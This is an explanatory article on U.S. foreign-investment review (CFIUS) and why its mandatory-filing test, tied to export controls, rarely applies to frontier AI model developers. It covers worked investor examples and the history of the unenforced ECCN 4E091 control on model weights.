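# Why mandatory CFIUS filings rarely reach frontier AI model developers

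## What is CFIUS, and when must it be told about an investment?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. President Gerald Ford set it up by executive order in 1975, and the Treasury Department chairs it. The investor and the company can choose whether to report most deals to the committee, but the law requires them to report some. The main test is whether the company makes technology subject to export controls. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually don't meet that test because the United States has never effectively controlled exports of the models themselves.

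### Who sits on the committee and what it can do

CFIUS has nine full members: the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, plus two White House offices, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming. The Department of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence also belong ex officio, while another five White House offices take part as observers.

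CFIUS draws its authority from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 and may consider only national security. If it finds no unresolved risk, it clears the deal, which then has a "safe harbor" against a second review in most circumstances. If it finds a risk, it can agree on conditions with the parties or impose them. Its annual report to Congress for 2025 lists examples, including limits on sharing trade secrets, separate computer networks, restrictions on access to certain systems, and a government-approved security officer. If no conditions would be enough, the committee can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can block the deal or, if it has already closed, order the investor to sell.

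Few cases reach the president. Companies filed 2,263 notices, the longer of the two filing forms, in the ten years to 2025, and presidents issued nine decisions on them. That count understates the committee's leverage. Of the notices filed in 2025, seven ended with the parties abandoning the deal because CFIUS found no workable conditions or proposed conditions they would not accept. CFIUS attached conditions to 25 of the year's notices, about 12 percent. Still, it approved more than 90 percent of the deals it reviewed over five years, according to a Treasury request for public comment quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

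### Control, and what the 2018 reform added

Before 2018, the committee could review only deals that could give a foreign person (an individual, a company or a government) control of an American business. Control is broader than majority ownership. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Control*, defines it as the power, used or not, to decide important matters for a company, such as selling its main assets, choosing new business lines or appointing its officers.

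Examples in the regulation show that an investor can have control with little equity. An investor with 7 percent of the voting shares and the right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control, as does one with 9 percent and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. An investor does not have control with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and a few standard minority protections, such as the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution.

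CFIUS may review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a U.S. company, whatever the company makes. Such a deal is called a control transaction, and a foreign takeover of a frontier developer would always qualify. But an AI company can also raise a great deal of money by selling minority stakes, and CFIUS could not review most of those sales until Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in August 2018.

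FIRRMA gave CFIUS authority over some non-controlling stakes and introduced the first mandatory filings. The background section of the U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2019), the proposed rule to implement most of the act, explains that Congress required filings for certain deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Congress only authorized CFIUS to require them for deals involving critical technologies. CFIUS used that power almost immediately, in a pilot program that began on November 10, 2018. The department's final rule of the same title (2020) took effect on February 13, 2020, and remains in force as amended.

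### When a small stake counts

CFIUS's authority over non-controlling stakes covers only what the rules call TID U.S. businesses (TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company qualifies if it makes, designs, tests or develops critical technologies, performs certain functions for listed critical infrastructure, or keeps or collects sensitive personal data of U.S. citizens.

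The Code of Federal Regulations defines "critical technologies" more narrowly than people ordinarily use the term. It lists six categories, each of which depends on another body of rules, and artificial intelligence is not a category of its own. The six are weapons on the U.S. Munitions List, certain items on the Commerce Department's export-control list, nuclear equipment and technology, nuclear facilities and materials, dangerous biological agents and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under a separate 2018 statute.

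A covered investment is a non-controlling stake in a TID U.S. business that gives the foreign investor at least one of three rights. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Covered investment*, sets no minimum percentage, so the size of the stake matters much less than the terms that come with it. (The rules exempt "excepted investors", who meet criteria tied to a few allied countries.) The rights are these:

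- **Access to material nonpublic technical information.** This means know-how outside the public domain that a company needs to develop or produce a critical technology, or inside knowledge of how critical infrastructure works. Financial results do not count. Nor does a bare announcement that the company has finished a prototype, if it comes without technical detail.
- **A place on the board.** Full membership counts, and so does an observer's seat, or the right to nominate somebody.
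- **A part in substantive decisions**, beyond voting one's shares, about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

A foreign investor in an American-run fund has not made a covered investment if it gets none of these rights over the fund's portfolio companies. This is true even if the investor has a seat on the fund's advisory board, as long as the seat gives it no control over the fund.

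The first right is access to material nonpublic technical information, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines in terms of critical technology or critical infrastructure. If a frontier AI developer works on neither, its technical secrets fall outside the definition, however sensitive they are. On that wording, an investor could see such a developer's training methods without acquiring the first right. A board seat would still count if the developer is a TID U.S. business for another reason, such as the personal data it holds.

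### Outside CFIUS's authority, optional, or mandatory

People often confuse whether CFIUS may review a deal with whether the parties must report it. Suppose a privately owned foreign company buys a stake in a frontier developer that holds sensitive personal data on Americans and, except in the last row, makes no critical technology.

| What the foreign company gets | May CFIUS review it? | Filing |
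|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, with ordinary votes and financial reports | No | None |
| 3 percent and a board observer's seat | Yes, as a covered investment | Optional |
| 60 percent | Yes, as a control transaction | Optional |
| 3 percent and an observer's seat, where the developer also makes a critical technology that needs a license for export to the buyer | Yes, as a covered investment | Mandatory |

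So a private foreign buyer could buy a majority stake in such a developer without being legally required to tell CFIUS first. Not telling it would still be risky, because the committee can open a review on its own initiative before or after a deal closes.

A filing is mandatory in two situations, both with exceptions. In the first, the American company makes a critical technology that it would need a U.S. government license to export to the investor or to certain of the investor's owners. In the second, a foreign government holds a substantial interest in the investor, and the investor acquires a substantial interest in a TID U.S. business.

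### Forms, deadlines and penalties

Parties can report a deal in a short declaration or a longer notice. A declaration is normally no more than five pages, and CFIUS has 30 days to respond to it. CFIUS can clear the deal, request a full notice, tell the parties it cannot decide on the information given, or begin a review itself. In 2025, it cleared 92 of the 140 declarations it received and requested a notice for 36.

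A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more days and, in extraordinary circumstances, one 15-day extension. CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices in 2025. The process can run past these limits because parties who run short of time can withdraw a notice, with the committee's approval, and file again. They did so 51 times with notices from 2025. Treasury expects to introduce a fast track for frequent filers in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

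When a filing is mandatory, the parties must submit it at least 30 days before the deal closes. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Mandatory declarations*, lets them file a notice instead of a declaration and close sooner if CFIUS clears the deal. The parties to 51 of the 2025 declarations stipulated that their filings were mandatory. Some of that year's notices may also have been mandatory, so 51 is the minimum number of mandatory filings.

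Under a final rule that Treasury published in the Federal Register (2024), the maximum penalty for missing a mandatory filing is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was $250,000 until the rule took effect on December 26, 2024. The change raised the maximum only for deals worth less than $5 million, and Treasury gave the low value of some deals as one reason for it. For a billion-dollar investment in an AI company, the maximum was already the value of the deal. CFIUS sets the actual penalty according to the nature of the violation, and may decide not to impose one.

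### Export controls in brief

The main trigger for a mandatory filing uses a test from export-control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. Its Commerce Control List describes the items it controls for specific reasons, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and intended use, so the same machine tool might need a license for one country but not for another. Most ordinary commercial products have no specific entry and usually need no license. BIS does not regulate technology that is already publicly available.

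If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the same room, the regulations treat that as an export to the colleague's home country (a "deemed export"), because someone who has learned how a technology works can take that knowledge home. Foreign investment raises a similar worry, since an investor with the right access could learn about technology that a customer abroad could not legally buy. It is therefore fairly natural to use export-license requirements to decide which investments must be reported to the government. But when the export-control list omits a technology, filing rules based on that list omit it too.

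### Why access to a frontier model is a security concern

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Producing good weights takes enormous computing power and skilled work, but copying them is about as easy as copying any other very large file.

Developers of closed models normally keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests. This lets them watch for misuse, refuse some requests and cut off abusive customers. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without those checks and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer can't recall the copy. If the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, whoever has the copy can use it to find them.

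Developers also keep their training methods secret, including how they select data, how they run training on very large numbers of chips, and which expensive experiments failed. These methods could help a rival build the next model, whereas weights would give it only the current one. Methods are also harder to protect, because they exist partly in documents and partly in people's memories. A board observer would probably see budgets and product plans far more often than weights or training methods, so the rights listed in the CFIUS rules are at best a rough measure of an investor's access to these secrets.

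Once CFIUS has a case, the risks it considers include the transfer of advanced technology to third parties through the buyer and the loss of American technological competitiveness in fields important to national security. Executive Order 14083, which President Biden signed in September 2022, names artificial intelligence among the technologies the committee should consider.

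## How does export-control law decide whether a filing is mandatory?

The main filing rule depends on whether the American company would need a U.S. license if it exported its critical technology to the investor. The rule covers both products and know-how.

A filing can be mandatory even if the company doesn't export or sell the technology. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Would Broaden CFIUS Mandatory Notification Requirements*, a 2020 legal commentary, gives the example of a manufacturing process that a company keeps for its own use. That process can trigger the filing requirement if sending it to the investor's country would require a license.

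The test is in section 800.401 of the CFIUS regulations and uses definitions from elsewhere in them. Its four steps cover the company's technology, the investor's rights, the license, and the exemptions.

### Does the company make a critical technology?

The table pairs the six categories in the Code of Federal Regulations with the licenses and authorizations that count for the filing test.

| Critical technology | Where the list is | License or authorization that counts |
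|---|---|---|
| Weapons, military equipment and related services | U.S. Munitions List | State Department |
| Commercial and dual-use items controlled for certain reasons | Commerce Control List | Commerce Department |
| Specially designed nuclear equipment, software and technology | Energy Department rules on assistance to foreign nuclear programs | Energy Department, except for one general authorization |
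| Nuclear facilities, equipment and material | Nuclear Regulatory Commission export rules | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Dangerous biological agents and toxins | Agriculture and health regulations | None of its own |
| Emerging and foundational technologies | Controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department |

The test includes no license specifically for biological agents, so they can trigger a mandatory filing only if another export regime also controls them.

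The second row matters most for most technology companies. An item on the Commerce Control List counts as a critical technology only if it is listed under a multilateral regime (for national security, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear nonproliferation or missile technology, for instance) or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. Unprocessed western red cedar is on the list, but it doesn't count because the Bureau of Industry and Security includes it among its short-supply controls, and short supply is not a qualifying reason. Products listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, including many fairly ordinary electronics, don't count either.

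Regional stability is the reason for control that matters most for AI. BIS cites it for its controls on advanced AI chips, and cited it for ECCN 4E091, the short-lived entry for model weights.

The U.S. Treasury Department can't add a technology to the definition of "critical technology" or remove one. When commenters asked for a narrower definition, Treasury replied that Congress had written it into FIRRMA and left the department no discretion to change it. The definition can still grow without Treasury acting, because a technology automatically becomes critical once BIS controls it under section 1758, as Treasury explained in its 2019 proposal.

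A company is a critical-technology business only if it produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops a critical technology. Buying or using the technology does not count, so a company does not become a critical-technology business by filling a data center with controlled chips. Under examples that Treasury added in January 2020, checking that a controlled part has the right fit and form is not "testing", but a company that has stopped making a controlled product and could still make it remains a TID U.S. business.

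Whether a filing is mandatory also depends on the date, because control lists change. The test is what counts as a critical technology on the earliest of several dates, usually the day the parties sign a binding agreement. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign company agrees to buy 10 percent of an American company, with two board seats. After they sign, the State Department adds one of the American company's products to the Munitions List. The parties don't have to file, although CFIUS may still have authority over the deal.

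That rule fixes the date for deciding what is a critical technology, but not for deciding whether a license would be necessary. So the parties might have to file if BIS extended an existing chip control to the investor's country between signing and closing.

### Does the investor get control or special rights?

The license test applies only to control transactions and covered investments. A purely passive stake ends the inquiry here, however sensitive the technology.

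In its answers to comments on the January 2020 rule, the U.S. Treasury Department took a broad view of the rights that make an investment covered. An investor with a right of access to technical information has made a covered investment even if it never uses that right. Treasury also added an example in which an investor joins the board of a parent company whose subsidiary makes the critical technology. It refused commenters' request for a minimum deal size below which CFIUS would have no authority.

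Startups often raise money through convertible instruments, which become shares later. Buying one is not a covered transaction if it gives the investor neither control nor any of the special rights. If conversion will give the investor either, and a filing is mandatory, the filing is due 30 days before the investor acquires that control or those rights.

The license test also applies only to companies that qualify as TID U.S. businesses through critical technology. A company that qualifies solely because it holds sensitive personal data or performs some function for critical infrastructure could face a mandatory filing only under the separate rule for foreign governments.

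### Would an export to the investor need a license?

At this step the parties imagine that the company exports its critical technology to the investor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must treat the investor as the end user and use an organization's principal place of business or an individual's nationality. An organization's principal place of business is where its management directs its activities, so registering an investment vehicle in a country subject to fewer export controls doesn't determine which country the parties use.

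A filing is mandatory if even one of the company's critical technologies needs a license. The proposal for the current rule (Federal Register, 2020) gives the example of an American company that designs several controlled products. The parties must file even though only one of the products, a Munitions List item, needs a license for the buyer's country.

The parties must then repeat the check for anyone who holds a direct or indirect voting interest of 25 percent or more in the investor. In one of the regulation's examples, a company based in Country F buys an American manufacturer. Exporting the manufacturer's technology to Country F requires no license. But a national of Country G owns 25 percent of the buyer, and an export to Country G would require one, so the parties must file.

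Two rules make it harder to hide ownership behind a chain of companies. First, a parent's interest in its subsidiary counts as 100 percent, where a parent is, broadly, a company that owns at least half of another. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 25 percent of the investor. The 60 percent counts as 100, so the Chinese company's interest in the investor is 25 percent. Multiplying the actual percentages would have given 15 percent, which is under the threshold. Second, the parties must add together the holdings of foreign owners who are related, act in concert or belong to the same foreign government.

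When a general partner runs a fund, the 25 percent threshold applies to interests in the general partner. So a foreign limited partner could supply most of the fund's money without counting as an owner under this test, unless it gets its own rights over the American company.

One commenter asked the U.S. Treasury Department to raise the threshold from 25 to 50 percent. Treasury declined, because owners below 50 percent could still have significant influence over the American company and its technology. The same is surely true of some owners below 25 percent, so Treasury's other reason, that companies need a clear number, probably explains more. Under the 25 percent threshold, an unrelated Chinese shareholder with 24 percent of a Japanese investor does not count.

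Whether a license is required usually depends on the investor's country, but it can also depend on who the investor is. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that face extra license requirements wherever they are, so an investor on that list may trigger a filing when an unlisted company from the same country would not.

### Which license exceptions count?

Export-control law often waives its own license requirements. BIS's *License Exceptions*, the part of the export regulations that contains these waivers, defines them as authorizations to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license. Nearly all of these exceptions have no effect on whether a CFIUS filing is mandatory. In one example from the CFIUS regulations, a company could export its technology to the investor's country without a license, under an exception for a broad group of countries, but the parties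 to the investment must still file.

The test honors three exceptions under the Commerce Department's rules:

- **Technology and software, unrestricted (TSU)**, which covers such things as operating instructions, sales information and bug fixes for products that the customer already has.
- **Part of the encryption exception (ENC)**. Ordinary commercial software often contains encryption, and strong encryption is on the Commerce Control List, so many software companies would face mandatory filings without it.
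- **Part of the strategic trade authorization (STA)**, which covers many exports to a list of close allies.

The Federal Register notice cites only "national security considerations" for choosing these three exceptions. All three require the investor itself to be eligible. If the company makes several technologies that would need a license, each technology must qualify for one of the exceptions for every person in the test.

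Commenters asked what "eligible" meant when no export was planned. The U.S. Treasury Department answered that the company must have done whatever the export rules require before a shipment. Reports and records required only after an export don't matter. For some encryption products, the company's own classification is enough. For others, the company must send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days. A software company that has never done this paperwork could find, in the middle of a funding round, that it has to choose between the 30-day wait and a CFIUS filing.

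License exemptions under the State Department's arms rules do not count at all.

### Who is exempt?

The other exemptions depend on who the investor is or how it holds its stake. Excepted investors, who come from a few allied countries, get the broadest exemption. CFIUS has no authority over their non-controlling investments, so those never require a filing. CFIUS can still review an excepted investor's purchase of control, but the license test does not require the parties to report it.

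The first excepted states were Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The U.S. Treasury Department pointed to their intelligence-sharing with the United States and the ties between their defense industries and its own. New Zealand joined them in 2022. Being based in one of these countries isn't enough by itself. Under the January 2020 rule:

- up to a quarter of the investor's board may be nationals of other foreign countries;
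- a foreign shareholder with 10 percent or more of the investor must come from an excepted state;
- if the investor is privately held, owners from excepted states or the United States must hold at least 80 percent of it;
- a felony conviction in the previous five years disqualifies it, as does a deferred-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department.

The ownership conditions also apply to the investor's parent companies. CFIUS doesn't certify investors, so the parties have to determine the investor's status themselves. Some commenters proposed a "trusted investor" category that would cover companies from other countries if they had a good record with CFIUS. Treasury declined to use such a category to decide CFIUS's authority, but said it would keep considering a waiver from mandatory filing.

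A fund is exempt from filing under the license test if a general partner manages it exclusively, that partner is American or ultimately controlled by Americans, and any foreign limited partner on an advisory committee has no control over the fund's decisions and no access to technical information. A foreign limited partner that gets access to a portfolio company's technical secrets may still have to file, even if the fund does not.

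One of two narrower exemptions covers foreign investments held through American companies that have a facility clearance and operate under a government-approved security agreement. The other covers purchases of control over certain airlines.

### Four investors in an AI chip designer

Consider an American company that designs advanced AI chips, and four foreign investors:

- **Investor A** is a Japanese company that takes 3 percent and sends an observer to board meetings.
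- **Investor B** is an Emirati state fund that takes 2 percent with no special rights.
- **Investor C** is the same fund, but it takes 30 percent and a board seat.
- **Investor D** is a Chinese-owned company that takes 1 percent and gets access to technical information.

None of them is an excepted investor, and no other exemption applies. Investors A and D have no large shareholders from third countries.

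The company easily meets the first step. Its most capable chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced, shows that the technology behind them falls under 3E001. BIS controls both for regional stability. If licensing follows BIS's 2023 chip rules, an export would need a license for China and the United Arab Emirates but not for Japan.

| Investor | May CFIUS review the deal? | Would an export need a license? | Filing |
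|---|---|---|---|
| A: Japanese company, 3 percent, board observer | Yes | No | Optional |
| B: Emirati state fund, 2 percent, no special rights | No | Yes | None |
| C: Emirati state fund, 30 percent, board seat | Yes | Yes | Mandatory |
| D: Chinese-owned company, 1 percent, technical access | Yes | Yes | Mandatory |

Investor A's deal is a covered investment because it gives the investor a board observer, and CFIUS could ask about it. Filing is voluntary because the company could export its chips to Japan without a license.

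Investor B gets none of the rights that would give CFIUS authority, so the parties don't need to consider whether a license is required. Investor C is the same fund, but it has a board seat, which makes its stake at least a covered investment. Its 30 percent holding might amount to control, depending on its other rights. Either way, the filing is mandatory because a license is required for the Emirates. A stake of that size would probably also meet the separate foreign-government test.

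Investor D has the smallest stake of the four but must file, and would still have to if it invested through an office in Singapore. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated May 31 that, wherever the recipient is located, advanced chips need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. The ownership rule would also require a filing, since a Chinese parent would own far more than 25 percent of the investing company.

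If a Chinese company invested on Investor A's terms, taking a 3 percent stake with a board observer in a business with the same technology, the filing would be mandatory. It would also be mandatory if Investor A stayed Japanese but a Chinese company bought a quarter of its voting shares.

If the company instead designed simple chips for washing machines, which BIS doesn't control for any of the qualifying reasons, none of the four investors would have to file. Investor D's access to the designs would not even make its investment a covered one, unless the company was a TID U.S. business for some other reason.

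A change in export rules can change whether a filing is mandatory, even if the deal stays the same. The AI Diffusion Rule put the most advanced chips under a worldwide license requirement, Japan included. It also created new license exceptions for allies, but those are not among the three that count under the filing test. Under the rule as written, Investor A would therefore have had to file as well. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes the confusion that followed when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. An older requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, dating from November 2023, had moved into the section that BIS was no longer enforcing, and companies were unsure whether it still applied. Because the filing test depends on license requirements, this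 kind of uncertainty affects investors too.

### Why Treasury replaced a list of industries

CFIUS introduced the first mandatory filings in November 2018 with a temporary pilot program, set out in the Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018). Regardless of whether the technology needed a license, a filing was mandatory if a foreign investor got control of, or specified rights in, an American company that made a critical technology and used it in, or designed it for, one of 27 industries. The program identified these industries by their codes in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which government statisticians use to sort businesses. They included aircraft, semiconductors, batteries, petrochemicals and biotechnology research, but no software or AI industry.

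Treasury said it acted before taking public comments because some foreign investors were using small stakes to influence American companies or learn about their technology, and because technology in certain industries was changing quickly. The pilot exempted no country because Treasury wanted a full picture of foreign investment in these industries. Treasury also warned that investors whose involvement might raise concerns were getting better at routing money through other jurisdictions.

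Companies found the industry codes hard to use. *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Reform and Final FIRRMA Rules* (2020), a law firm's analysis on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, pointed out that there is no definitive way to establish a company's code, that a "primary" code may miss part of its business, and that many companies had little experience with the system. For example, it could be unclear whether a chip designer that pays a factory in Taiwan to make its chips is in semiconductor manufacturing, and under the pilot, a mandatory filing could depend on the answer.

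More than 60 organizations commented on CFIUS's new regulations, according to Holland & Knight (2020). Some wanted the U.S. Treasury Department to drop the mandatory filing requirement for critical technologies. Others wanted to limit it to emerging and foundational technologies, or to exempt biotechnology or non-sensitive encryption software. The rule that took effect in February 2020 added several exemptions that commenters had requested, including those for excepted investors and American-run funds. Treasury kept the industry list in that rule but said it expected to replace it with a test based on export licenses.

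Treasury proposed the license test in May 2020, and it took effect on October 15. In the Federal Register notice, Treasury argued that export controls already rest on national security judgments that consider the item, the user and the country together. An industry code contains no information about the buyer. Treasury also expected little extra work for companies, since those with critical technologies already knew their export classifications, or should have. That assumption is reasonable for a maker of missile parts, but less so for a young software company that has never exported anything.

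Commenters generally supported the change. In response to their comments, the U.S. Treasury Department fixed the date for assessing critical technologies and explained what eligibility for a license exception meant. (One relic survives. The first worked example in the current regulation still depends on the industry list that Treasury deleted in 2020, and it is best ignored.)

Egan, Baker and Abrams (2020), in *New CFIUS “Critical Technology” Mandatory Filing Rules Increase Importance of Export Controls*, predicted that the new test would lead to fewer mandatory filings by investors from allied countries and relatively more by those from countries under stricter controls, such as China. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings* (2020), expected the number to rise for China and Russia. The four investors fit the first prediction.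 Only C and D must file under the license test, whereas Investor A would also have had to file under the pilot if chip design counted as one of the listed industries.

The change made much less difference for AI developers. The pilot covered only companies that worked in or for a listed industry and made a critical technology, and a company building only AI models would usually fail both requirements. The 2020 rule removed the industry requirement but kept the critical-technology one.

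## Why do AI model weights not count as critical technology?

Model weights could become a critical technology in two ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could put them on the Commerce Control List for one of the qualifying reasons, or it could control them as an emerging technology under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. BIS has listed weights only once, under ECCN 4E091. That entry was in the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS never enforced it.

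### Attempts to control AI before 2025

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act together with FIRRMA in August 2018. Section 1758 requires the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and to control their export. That November, BIS published a notice that named 14 broad fields as candidates. One was AI and machine learning, with examples such as neural networks, computer vision and speech processing. The notice only requested comments, so it added nothing to the control list.

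The control that followed was much narrower. In January 2020, BIS began to require a license to export, to any country except Canada, software specially designed to train neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images and similar geospatial data. The control applied only to software with particular features, such as a graphical interface for marking objects in the images. General-purpose language models did not fit this description. BIS used a temporary classification, which lapses after a year unless the bureau renews it.

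The reason BIS gave for that control was regional stability, which is one of the qualifying reasons in the CFIUS definition. So a small company selling this kind of image software had a critical technology, even though the largest language models did not count as one.

From October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips and chip-making equipment but not AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, explains that these restrictions were meant to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI themselves. By 2025, BIS had concluded that controlling existing models would be ineffective because copies of their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. This probably also explains part of the earlier delay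 in restricting models.

### How export rules treat weights that have no entry

Commercial items that fall under the export regulations but are not listed on the Commerce Control List belong to a catch-all class called EAR99. The unpublished weights of a general-purpose model are not listed, so they normally fall into this class. A developer can usually send an EAR99 item to a customer in France, or to an ordinary company in China, without a license. The developer would need a license to send it to North Korea, to an organization on the Entity List, or for certain prohibited uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

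These remaining license requirements don't make a CFIUS filing mandatory. For example, if an investor is on the Entity List, a developer would need a license to send it any item, including weights. The investment still wouldn't require a filing, because the filing test applies only to critical technologies, and an EAR99 item is not on the list that defines them.

The export regulations do not cover published weights. Under the regulations, technology and software count as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and weights that anyone can download normally meet this test. Two equally capable models can therefore have different legal statuses if only one has published weights. BIS kept this distinction when it wrote its control on weights.

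### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The heading of the entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined parameters as any value a model learns during training, which is another way of saying its weights. (Parts of the rule's introduction put the threshold at "more than" 10^26, but the entry itself used "or more".)

BIS chose the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's ability, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. The count included all training, from the first run to later fine-tuning, but not the collection and selection of data. For a simple network, the rule gave a worked calculation. If the network has N weights, passing one piece of training data forward through it takes 2N operations, and the backward pass that works out how to adjust the weights takes 4N more.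 Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

6 × N × D operations.

By this formula, a language model with one trillion weights, all used at every step, would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

The entry had a rule to keep developers from staying under the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train that model too.

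Three exclusions limited the entry:

- **Published weights.** The entry did not cover them at any size. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now".
- **Closed models no better than the best open one.** The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model, so its effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights weaker than those available for free.
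- **Modified open models.** A company could take published weights and train them further in private, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

BIS described models trained with 10^26 operations as the next generation, so the entry may have covered very few models in January 2025. The largest developers have almost certainly trained models above that threshold since then. How many of those models the entry would have covered by late 2026 depends on the second exclusion, which would have lifted the control on a closed model once an open model matched it. But a developer needs only one controlled model to count as a critical technology business for CFIUS purposes.

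The entry did not restrict using a model over the internet. BIS wrote that it was controlling where weights were stored and that foreign customers could keep using even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces.

### Licenses and the exception for allies

Anyone exporting weights controlled under 4E091 needed a license for every destination. BIS gave regional stability as the main reason for the control, so the weights met the CFIUS definition of critical technology without any action by Treasury. The license requirement also covered many weights trained abroad on chips subject to U.S. export rules.

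The introduction to the rule is inconsistent about how BIS would handle applications. It describes a presumption of denial for every application, meaning that BIS would refuse unless the applicant gave it good reason not to, but elsewhere describes a presumption of approval for close allies. The regulation itself set a presumption of denial only for recipients that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside a list of allied destinations.

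The list had 18 foreign members, 12 of them in Europe, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies headquartered in these places could receive model weights without a license under a new exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). They could store the weights in most countries, but not in Macau or countries under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. The storage site also had to meet specified security standards, though BIS delayed that condition until January 2026.

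BIS said AIA was the only license exception available for the entry and expressly barred use of the strategic trade authorization. Both points matter for the CFIUS test.

Showing weights to a foreign engineer in California would ordinarily count as an export, but a separate provision of the rule exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a country on the allied list. An investor's board representative would not normally be such an employee.

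### From announcement to removal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. The difference between the effective date and the compliance date matters for CFIUS, and GAO, the congressional audit agency, also treats them as separate.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, from Akin. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, reported that BIS planned to formalize the rescission "shortly" with a Federal Register notice.

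In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release amounted to a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, reports that BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later but gives no firm explanation.

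The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a rule mostly about chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that BIS had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and was formalizing the rescission it announced in May 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), confirms that the new rule removed ECCN 4E091. BIS kept a few parts of the old framework that concern chips.

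### Could an unenforced entry require a filing?

The license test makes a filing mandatory only if the technology is critical and exporting it to the investor would require a U.S. license. For the first four months after model weights were listed under 4E091, they probably met only the first condition. They were on the control list from January 13, 2025, for a qualifying reason, but BIS did not require exporters to comply until May 15. A developer could therefore have sent its weights abroad in March without a license.

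After May 15, the regulations as written seem to require a filing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the duty to file depends on whether a U.S. regulatory authorization "would be required". The CFIUS definition of that term, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *U.S. regulatory authorization*, includes any Commerce Department license under the export regulations. Neither provision has an exception for license requirements that Commerce has decided not to enforce. A press release and an instruction to enforcement staff don't amend a regulation, and BIS evidently thought it needed a further rule to remove the entry.

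There is also a reasonable case against a filing duty. Commerce, a member of CFIUS, had said publicly that it would not enforce the license requirement, so no exporter would have expected to apply for a license under it. CFIUS would have looked odd penalizing an investor for ignoring that requirement. The wording better supports a filing duty, but CFIUS probably would not have enforced one.

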